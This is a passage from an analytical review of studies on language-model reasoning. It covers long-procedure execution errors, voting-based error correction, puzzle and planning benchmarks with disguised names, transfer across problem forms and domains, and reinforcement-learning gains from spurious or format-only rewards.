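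Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer that the models have a real weakness in reasoning. Their experiment rules out the output limit as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out compounding errors. The eight-disc puzzle still takes at least 255 moves, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model with 99% accuracy per move would succeed about 8% of the time, so ten attempts could easily produce no successes. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

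The results for River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, as used in the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested failed to solve. Not all reasoning models of the time therefore failed on that small puzzle.

The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a boat for three. A boat for four is easier because it allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Actors never leave their agents, so the routine never breaks the rules, and it moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. With a boat for three, two pairs can't travel together, so the solver has to plan more carefully. A curve that measured difficulty only by the number of pairs would not show this difference.

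### Testing execution alone

Researchers can separate finding a method from carrying it out by supplying the method. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), one prompt gives a rule for every move in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position shows which disc to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The prompt names the discs with scrambled numbers, which makes it harder to recite a familiar solution, and asks for only the first 30 moves. In the *LEAD* (2026) experiments, the model instead continues from a position partway through the puzzle and doesn't have to solve the rest.

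*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind OMEGA) tested execution with short computer programs. Its generator writes Python functions that use only simple operations, such as adding two numbers, repeating a loop or removing an item from a list. The model receives a function, four worked examples and a new input. It must then write down every line the computer would execute and every value that changes. The answers average 13 steps in the shortest group and 246 in the longest, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right.

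Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 95.1% of these right with extra working and 86.1% without. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.0%, and the smallest, with 8 billion, scored 6.5%. All the models did worse on longer programs. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored over 95% on the shortest group and 82% on the longest. If it was equally reliable at every step, 82% over 246 steps corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy per step.

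Claude's result makes it unlikely that models are generally unable to carry out a given procedure of more than 100 steps. The worked examples may have helped, since Apple's prompts contained only a short sample solution. Many of the mistakes seem to have been random. When Sun, Hsieh and colleagues took the most common of 31 answers from QwQ-32B, its score rose from 86.6% to 96.1%. GPT-4o averaged 112.5 correct steps out of about 126 before its first mistake, but it completed only 76.4% of the programs, often failing because it skipped steps near the end.

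Models did much worse on an arithmetic test when it had more steps. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models two starting numbers and a list of calculations, each of which combines two earlier values. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Even Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, lost more than 55 percentage points.

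These averages fall more slowly than pⁿ. A single model with a constant error rate that scored 63% on five steps would solve about 1 in 6,500 problems with 95 steps. The real curve is flatter because it averages over strong and weak models, and over easy and hard arithmetic. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where the values can become very large.

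Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values in the ten models that usually wrote them down, and found several causes of failure:

- **No usable answer.** This accounted for 29% of wrong answers with 5 steps and 43% with 95.
- **Arithmetic slips.** These were the most common type of first error. Some were only small approximations, which counted as errors because each value had to be within 0.1% of the correct result for that step.
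- **Losing track.** Models used the wrong earlier value, swapped two values or skipped a step. These mistakes rose from 22.5% of first errors in short procedures to 36.3% in long ones.

Large numbers explain only part of the decline, since accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100. The distance between related steps also affected accuracy. When a calculation could use values from up to seven steps earlier, average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower than when it used only the most recent ones. Two cooking problems with the same number of steps could differ in this way if every step in one follows from the step just before it, while the other has a step that uses a result from much earlier.

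Models also sometimes reached the correct final answer despite a wrong intermediate step. For seven of the ten models, this happened on between 12% and 20% of all problems. Panda and colleagues did not test leading commercial models, so their results are only weak evidence of how those models would perform.

### A million moves without a mistake

If execution errors are mostly random, a system can catch them by checking each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single attempt would need an error rate of about 1 in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of success.

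MAKER gives each agent a single move to decide, so no agent has to write a long answer. Several agents vote on each move until one option leads by k votes. The system doesn't count replies that show signs of trouble.

A small calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

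1 / (1 + (0.01/0.99)^k).

With a required lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million moves, and the whole solution succeeds about a third of the time. Raising the required lead to four reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million moves and increases the success rate to 99%, using a little over four votes per move on average.

MAKER depends on mistakes being random. If a model usually made the same mistake in a certain position, more votes would make the wrong move more likely to win. The task also has to divide into small steps that agents can handle separately, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and harder for a puzzle that needs a search. MAKER's success shows that failure on long puzzles can come from how people use a model, even when the model is good enough at each step, but it doesn't show that one model could write the whole solution in a single answer.

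### Do other tasks show the same cliff?

Reasoning Gym has generators for more than 100 tasks, compared with the four puzzles in the Apple dispute. Stojanovski and colleagues tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on an easy and a hard version of each task. On the hard versions, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 63.5% and 59.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not use extended reasoning, scored 40.3%.

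The drop from easy to hard varied a great deal between domains:

| Domain | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −71.9 points | −61.8 points |
| Graphs | −33.8 points | −29.6 points |
| Geometry | −33.1 points | −11.8 points |
| Algorithms | −25.6 points | −27.9 points |

Stojanovski and colleagues call this a "difficulty cliff" and suggest that models may apply solution templates instead of robust strategies. But results at only two difficulty settings can't show whether performance falls suddenly or steadily. The size of a drop also depends on how much harder the designers made the second version, so the table doesn't show that models cope worse with added difficulty in code than in graphs. It is safer to compare models within a domain, such as geometry, where o3-mini lost almost three times as many points as R1 from the same change.

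BeyondBench covers more problem sizes. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on its 44 tasks. The easy tasks include sorting and arithmetic, the medium ones involve number sequences, and the hard ones include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Models scored 80–90% on 4 × 4 Sudoku grids and less than 10% on the usual 9 × 9 grids. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more. With seven discs, ordinary models made their first mistake at about move 23 of 127, and reasoning models at about move 89.

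Accuracy didn't always fall sharply as problems got bigger. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points need different colours, the open model GPT-OSS's accuracy fell only from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40. In word puzzles where each letter stands for a digit, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words became longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger problems of this kind can give the solver more structure to use. A longer word adds more columns to the sum, and each column rules out some digits.

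Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 59.8% with 8 billion parameters, 66.3% with 14 billion and 68.1% with 32 billion. Sinha and colleagues point out that a small gain in accuracy can allow a model to complete much longer tasks. The averages don't show whether the gain from 14 to 32 billion parameters did this, and finding out would require separate curves for each model size.

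### What do tools change?

A model that can run code doesn't have to carry out every step itself. The Decoder reported that Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, made this argument about the Apple puzzles. Chan thinks a model that writes a program instead of listing 32,767 moves shows good judgement, and that researchers should ask what the whole system can do. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to using software in an exam that asks students to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method.

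BeyondBench measured the difference. These are the scores on its hard tasks, in per cent:

| Model | No tools | Running code | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3 | 48.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

Without tools, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as the much smaller GPT-5-nano. With all tools available, the two were only 1.9 points apart. The score with tools mostly measures whether a model can hand the problem to the right program. Srivastava and colleagues found that this skill also varies between models, with GPT-5 using tools successfully 94.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B.

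GPT-5-nano's 21-point gain from having all the tools instead of code alone is puzzling. The other two tools were a calculator, which should add little for a model that can run code, and web search, which Srivastava and colleagues found made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the table is also uncertain, because the main ranking gives it 56.2% on the hard tasks.

Mixing scores obtained with and without tools can reverse a comparison. The main ranking uses GPT-5's score with tools, which is 71.7% on the hard tasks, and places it above the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, at 59.4%. There is no indication in the ranking that GPT-OSS-120B had tools. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 50.3%, about nine points below GPT-OSS-120B.

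## Does a skill carry over when the same problem is put in another form or field?

A skill often carries over only in part. Models from 2023 and 2024 failed many problems they could otherwise solve when researchers disguised the wording or changed a convention such as the number base. Disguising a planning problem hurts the strongest recent models much less. Small models trained on one form of a problem still gain little on another. It is less clear whether skills carry over from one science to another, because the main experiment on this can't support its conclusion.

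Isomorphic tasks are the most direct test of generality because they require the same procedure but present the problem differently. If a model reliably solves one version and fails the other, the cause must be a difference in presentation or in the background knowledge required. The model may misread the new version, fail to recognise that a method it knows applies, or make more mistakes with unfamiliar symbols. This conclusion holds only if both versions require the same work, and in practice they often differ slightly.

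### Arithmetic in base nine

In base nine, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 15 + 26 is 42, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two ones. Anyone who understands column addition can do this, but almost all the sums in a model's training data are in base ten.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023; not the group behind RandomCalculation) called such variants "counterfactual" tasks. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the problem and w is the set of conventions, and change w while keeping f and the reasoning it needs. Their 11 tasks included adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, running programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

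All four tested models generally did worse on the variants. GPT-4 got over 95% of additions right in base 10 but under 20% in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*.

To check whether models had simply ignored the instruction to use base nine, Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions that depend on it, such as which number follows 18 (in base nine, it is 20). GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so ignoring the instruction explains little of its drop in performance. Familiarity explains more, since models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. On guitar chords with altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with the most popular alternative tuning. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic but left much of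 it.

The variants may also be slightly harder. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. These differences can't plausibly explain a fall of more than 75 points in two-digit addition. Differences in difficulty matter more in a melody task, where the model has to name a certain note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

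Most scores on the variants were better than guessing, and models that did well on the standard tasks usually did well on the variants too, so the results don't show that the models only recited. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reported similar gaps in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When problems contained rules that contradict known facts, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

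Repeated attempts can help show what causes such a gap. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of 1 to 10 digits, and let them attempt each problem 32 times. Some models with similar first-attempt accuracy differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. Suppose a model gets 10% of base-7 problems right on the first attempt. If it knows the method but often slips, and has an independent 10% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it will solve about 97% of them at least once (1 − 0.9³²). If it can solve only the easiest tenth, it will still have solved only 10% after 32 attempts.

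### Planning in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions and relations in Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also used, but keeps all the rules. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results for 600 problems with three to five blocks. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in both versions. Among ordinary language models, the largest Llama 3.1 had the best score on Blocksworld, 62.6%, and none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

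GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems, but its score on the disguised ones rose only to 10% when the prompt told it how to translate the terms back. Not knowing what the new names stood for therefore explains little of the drop.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better, solving 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings, but those problems were also written in a formal planning language, so the strings may not account for the whole difference. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop for o1-preview in Logistics, a set of delivery problems, from 94% on the plain version to 52% on the disguised one.

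Newer models have narrowed the gap on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360:

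| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and its performance doesn't depend on the names used in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many, even when the names were disguised.

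A disguise works only if the model doesn't recognise the original domain. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, which it identified from the structure of the rules alone. It never recognised the other four. With the disguise, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 104 to 97 tasks in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen less in the recognised domains, so recognition seems to have made little difference.

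Disguising the tasks still made Gemini 3.1 Pro write much more reasoning, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Small differences between individual domains mean little. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tests models on the same 40 small Blocksworld problems while replacing more and more of the action and relation names. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. Renaming didn't change the shortest plan for each problem, so the problems themselves didn't get harder. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how well the model can interpret the names. Part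 of the drop may come from copying errors, since one wrongly copied name makes a plan invalid, and malformed actions were among the errors that became more common.

Renaming leaves a problem's layout unchanged, but researchers could change the layout too. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) treats a Blocksworld problem as equivalent to following a series of paths through a star-shaped graph, so a generator could pose the same problem without mentioning blocks.

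### Training on one form and testing on another

Lin and colleagues controlled how much training each model had on the prose, graph and code versions of their planning problems. Each version had 1,364 problems for training and 225 for testing.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on one form at a time and tested them on all three. They compared four training methods. The simplest, plain fine-tuning, teaches a model the answers without working. In distillation, the model imitates correct worked solutions from a larger model. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model learns from its own correct solutions over ten rounds. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem 16 times.

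All four methods helped mainly with the form the model had practised. Training on graphs or code improved prose scores only a little, if at all, and sometimes lowered them. GRPO gave the best results on the practised form, but lost much of its advantage on the others. Larger models and models from the Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families showed the same pattern. It also appeared in physics, where a small Qwen model solved 28.0% of the prose problems after training on code versions, compared with 47.5% after training on prose.

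In one printed example, the model trained on graphs had to find the shortest time for a fishing trip that involves driving to a shop (10 minutes), comparing rods (30), buying a rod and buying bait (5 each, at the same time), driving to a lake (20) and renting a boat (15). The correct answer is 80 minutes, but the model added up all six steps and got 85. It had learned to search for the longest path in a graph but didn't apply that method to the story.

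The three forms are not perfectly matched, which may explain part of the gap. The model must find the longest path in the graph version and the shortest possible time in the prose version, so only the prose version requires it to realise that the two are the same. The code version includes the search algorithm and gives every time in minutes, whereas a prose problem may mix hours and minutes.

Lin and colleagues then tried a two-stage curriculum, in which the model practises on graphs first and on prose afterwards. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and a training step here is one update of its parameters:

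| Training | Accuracy on prose |
|---|---|
| Graphs for 40 steps, then prose for 40 | 0.782 |
| Prose for 80 steps | 0.698 |
| Graphs and code, then prose | 0.533 |
| Prose for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 0.431 |
| Code for 40 steps, then prose for 40 | 0.382 |
| Graphs and prose mixed, for 40 steps | 0.382 |

Training the small model on graphs and then on prose gave 19 more correct answers out of 225 than spending the same number of steps on prose alone, a statistically significant gain. Its accuracy of 0.782 matched that of GPT-4o, which had no training on the task. The reverse order did badly, probably because the later training on graphs overwrote some of what the model had learned from prose. After 40 steps of prose alone, the model's accuracy had been 0.538.

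The useful rule may be to begin with whichever form the model learns well. Lin and colleagues also stress a strong first stage, but they describe the curriculum as symbols first, then natural language, which is broader than the table supports. Starting with code made the prose score worse. The model learned graphs quickly and code slowly, reaching only 0.338 on code after 40 steps. Starting with graphs also raised its code score to 0.787, compared with 0.373 after 80 steps of code alone.

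The benefit also depended on reinforcement learning. With standard fine-tuning, the same order raised accuracy only from 0.244 to 0.249. With GRPO on Olmo 2 7B, the curriculum scored 0.631 and prose alone 0.613, a difference of about four problems. The gain was clearer on prose in African American Vernacular English, a dialect absent from the task training. There, Olmo scored 0.569 with the curriculum and 0.431 with prose alone, and the small Qwen model scored 0.573 and 0.507.

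As for why the curriculum works, the answers that Lin and colleagues examined suggest that the model trained only on prose picked one chain of steps and added it up, while the curriculum taught it to compare several chains. Lin and colleagues call this a kind of analogy. They measured the similarity of two problems as

AS = 0.4 × (overlap in step times) + 0.6 × (overlap in dependency structure).

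Success on a test problem correlated slightly more with its similarity to the closest problems the model had learned (0.265) than with the number of similar problems it had learned (0.245). The difference is too small to show which measure better predicts success, especially since each figure is the best of nine or ten settings.

Researchers can also look for a shared procedure inside the network. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, had Qwen2.5-7B name the next or previous item among the numbers 0 to 15 and among the letters a to p. Shan subtracted the network's internal state for "next" on a number from its state for "previous", and added the difference while the model was working out "next" for a letter. If numbers and letters share a procedure, this should shift the model's preference towards the previous letter, for example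 from j towards h when it is given i. The intervention did so, and more strongly than random changes of the same size. But this was the only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, symbols and operations to pass both rounds of testing. Most of the others never reached the second-round measurement because the model didn't perform the tasks accurately enough. The experiment therefore shows that a shared procedure can exist, but provides little evidence about how common it is.

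### The same steps in two sciences

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, paired problems from different sciences to separate reasoning from knowledge. Let K(q) be the set of formulas, constants and other facts needed to solve problem q. Two problems q and q′ are an isomorphic pair if they meet four conditions:

1. They come from different sciences.
2. They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values.
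3. A one-to-one mapping φ from K(q) to K(q′) turns the solution of q into the solution of q′ when φ(k) replaces each fact k.
4. The two problems share no such facts, so K(q) ∩ K(q′) = ∅.

The benchmark has 144 pairs from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, and each problem takes three to five steps. Abdaljalil and colleagues used them to compare reasoning models with standard ones. In two of their five comparisons, they switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and in the other three they compared two different models.

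They counted a gain whenever the reasoning model solved a problem that the standard one failed. Gains occurred in 69 pairs. In 63 of these, the reasoning model gained on only one of the two problems, and in the other 6 it gained on both. They argue that better reasoning should help with both problems, since the steps are the same. They therefore call the 63 gains on a single problem knowledge-dependent and conclude that 91.3% of the gains come from using knowledge better.

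That conclusion doesn't follow, because rare gains will seldom fall on both problems of a pair whatever causes them. Suppose each problem has an independent probability g of showing a gain. Both problems then show one with probability g², and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − g)² = 2g − g². The share of gains that appear on both is

g² / (2g − g²) = g / (2 − g).

The five comparisons cover 720 pairs (5 × 144), or 1,440 problems. Of those problems, 75 showed a gain, 63 in pairs where only one problem improved and 12 in the six pairs where both did. The gain rate g is therefore about 5.2%. If gains within a pair were unrelated, both problems would have improved in about 2.7% of the pairs with any gain (0.052/1.948). The observed share was 8.7% (6 of 69). Unrelated gains would have put the "knowledge-dependent" share at about 97%, above the reported 91.3%, so the high reported figure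 mainly reflects how rare gains were.

Six pairs showed gains on both problems, compared with about two expected by chance. Reasoning could sometimes help with a procedure that the two problems share, but the gains could also reflect other things they have in common, such as the answer format. Four of the six cases come from a single comparison, between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Leaving out empty and cut-off answers doesn't settle the question. Abdaljalil and colleagues did this for three of the comparisons, which left 758 valid problem results, or at most 379 complete pairs. At least one problem improved in 36 pairs, and both improved in two of those (5.6%). The formula again predicts about 3%, or roughly one pair, and a difference of one pair is too small to be evidence either way.

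There may also have been little real gain to explain. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 correct answers and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Many of the gains could therefore be due to chance. The prompt also told every model to think step by step, so the standard models were reasoning too.

IsoSci uses matched pairs of problems, but it does not generate them procedurally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a partner for each original problem, and three language models, including Claude, judged the pairs. Two human experts rated a sample of 50 and mostly agreed with the judges, but no program guarantees that the steps match or that the answers are right.

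Even the examples that Abdaljalil and colleagues printed contain mistakes. One physics problem says that a liquid flows at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm wide, and asks for its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. The solver has to square the ratio of the widths, which gives 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s. The matching chemistry problem gives areas instead of widths, so the solver can calculate 0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08 without squaring the ratio.

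Another pair asks for the probability that a sample average falls within a range. Both problems rely on the same statistical facts, which breaks the fourth condition. Both have the stored answer 0.6247, which is correct for the original, but the partner's correct answer is about 0.878. A model that solved the partner correctly would get no credit, so the pair could show a one-sided gain that has nothing to do with knowledge.

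A generator could avoid these faults by building both problems from one solution procedure and computing both answers. It could also produce a hundred instances of each problem. Researchers could then measure how much reasoning raises the success rate for each problem in a pair, which they can't do with a single answer per problem.

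## Does training on some kinds of task improve others?

Training on one kind of task often improves performance on others, but the gains usually shrink as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. Training on generated puzzles has raised small models' scores on other puzzles by as much as 29 points. In two of the broadest studies, the average gain on outside benchmarks was about three points. Part of the improvement comes from models learning to present their answers properly or making better use of skills they already had, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the model has learned a new skill. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is weak evidence of how much the largest models would gain.

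### How a transfer experiment works

Researchers train copies of one model on different task families and test each copy on families it wasn't trained on. New instances from a training family only test whether the model has learned that family. Holding out a whole family tests whether the skill extends to other families in the same domain, and holding out a whole domain tests whether it extends to other domains. An outside benchmark is a stricter test, because generators from one collection often use similar wording and answer formats.

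The results form a matrix, with the training domains along one side and the test domains along the other. Each cell holds a change in accuracy:

Δ(s→t) = A(s→t) − A₀(t),

where A₀(t) is the model's accuracy on domain t before training and A(s→t) is its accuracy after training on domain s. A single cell can mislead. If training on algebra raises geometry by 10 points, algebra may have taught something useful for geometry. But if training on logic and on games also raises geometry by 10 points, the cause is more likely something that all three kinds of training have in common.

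Most of these experiments use GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the planning experiments above, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The verifier gives answer i a reward rᵢ, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the algorithm calculates the answer's advantage:

aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

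The model never sees a worked solution, so it can only build on correct answers it happens to produce. If it solves a problem 3% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 39% chance of containing a correct one. At 0.1%, the chance is less than 2%. In *ArgGYM*, the generator of problems about conflicting arguments, only 1 of the model's 2,480 answers to one type of problem earned a reward during training. The trained model still solved none of these problems.

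### Two transfer matrices

Stojanovski and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one Reasoning Gym domain at a time. They first measured transfer within each domain by holding out one task and testing the model on 50 problems from it in each of three runs. Scores rose in all five domains, with gains ranging from 2.0 points in cognition, which covers pattern puzzles, to 11.7 points in algebra. The smallest gains are weak evidence of transfer, because 2 points is one problem out of 50 and all three runs used the same 50 problems.

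They then tested the trained models on other domains, again with three runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the untrained model in brackets:

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 (+29.1) | – | 45.6 (+21.8) |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 (+7.2) | – | 16.4 (+2.9) | – |
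| ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 (−2.3) | – | – | 4.3 (−2.2) |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 (+16.6) | 45.2 (+15.6) | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 (+13.3) | 24.7 (+13.1) |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 (+0.8) | – | 7.6 (−0.8) | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 (+22.3) | – | 6.8 (+6.0) |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 (+9.1) | 22.5 (+2.7) |

Scores rose in 13 of the 16 combinations. Stojanovski and colleagues call this strong evidence that the training develops reasoning skills that transfer well beyond the practised domain. They suggest, for example, that practice with algorithms teaches a way of following procedures that also helps in algebra and geometry.

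The individual rows suggest another explanation, an effect common to all the training. In three domains, the kind of training hardly mattered. Arithmetic gained about as much from algebra as from algorithms, cognition gained about as much from logic as from games, and the two losses on ARC were almost equal. Games training also raised algebra by 21.8 points, although it raised the score on a held-out game only from 0% to 3.3%. A common effect would not explain geometry, where training on algorithms helped nearly four times as much as training on games.

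Reasoning Gym's matrix has many empty cells, but *Gym-V* (2026) provides a complete one for puzzles shown as images. It covers six domains, with two task families held out of training in each. Gains again depended heavily on the test domain. Cognition scores rose by at least 4.6 points and logic scores by at least 5.8, whichever domain the model was trained on, while graph scores never rose by more than 1.4. Training on the puzzle domain even raised logic scores slightly more than training on logic did (9.9 points against 9.0).

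*Gym-V* measures how broadly a training domain transfers by adding up all its positive gains. Cognition comes first with 33.1 points, but half of that is the gain on cognition itself. Without each domain's gain on itself, algorithms come first with 27.8 points and cognition falls to fifth of six with 16.4. Geometry comes last on both measures, and training on it lowered puzzle scores by 3.4 points. *Gym-V* suggests this is because many geometry tasks only require reading a quantity off the picture, a habit that fails when a problem needs several steps. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the matrix.

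Losses like these also occur when models learn to act as agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time, such as an online shop or a box-pushing puzzle, and found that their success rates often fell in environments they had not trained in.

### Did the model learn a skill or a format?

Reasoning Gym's training gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. The scores in the table count only correct answers, but formatting can still affect them, because a verifier that can't find an answer marks it wrong. If a model solves half of the problems but formats only half of its answers correctly, it scores 25%, and learning the format would double its score without improving its reasoning. Practice in any domain could teach the format, which would explain why different kinds of training often produced similar gains.

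The results on outside benchmarks are consistent with this explanation. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on a mixture of algebra, arithmetic and geometry. Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, where the prompt contained no examples. It gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K, where the prompt included eight worked examples of how to answer, and that gain was well within the margin of error. Llama trained for longer but gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. Llama may already have been able to format its answers, but the difference between the models could have other causes.

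Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found signs of the same problem in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the scores these papers reported for the models before training with scores from the models' developers or standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Better prompts, a suitable temperature, a longer output limit or more careful extraction of answers could have produced such gains without any training.

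### Rewards that contain no information

One of those seven papers has the most surprising results. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried less and less information about the correct answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. These are the gains:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
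| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding the layout alone gave almost half of the gain from correct rewards, and random rewards gave a larger gain than layout rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model's gain from them must have come from something it could already do or from a side effect of the training algorithm. The same random and wrong rewards usually didn't improve Llama and Olmo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

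Shao and colleagues suspect that the training draws out skills the model picked up in pretraining. They found that before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers included Python code as part of the reasoning, even though the model can't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more.

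But the switch to code can explain only part of the gain. If 90% of answers used code and each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, the score would be 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer used code, the score would be only 60.9%, whereas training with random rewards raised it to 70.8%. The answers must also have improved in some other way, perhaps in their layout.

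Memorised answers are another possible source. As discussed earlier, Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, and that random rewards gave no reliable gain on fresh arithmetic. Shao and colleagues' AIME results show a similar contrast. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. These figures are uncertain because there are only 30 problems a year. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

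*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its experiments against this charge by noting that its training problems don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the concern is whether the model had seen the test problems before reinforcement learning began. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the cause as an open question. It lists contamination, the clipping effect described earlier and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and notes that the studies behind them used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

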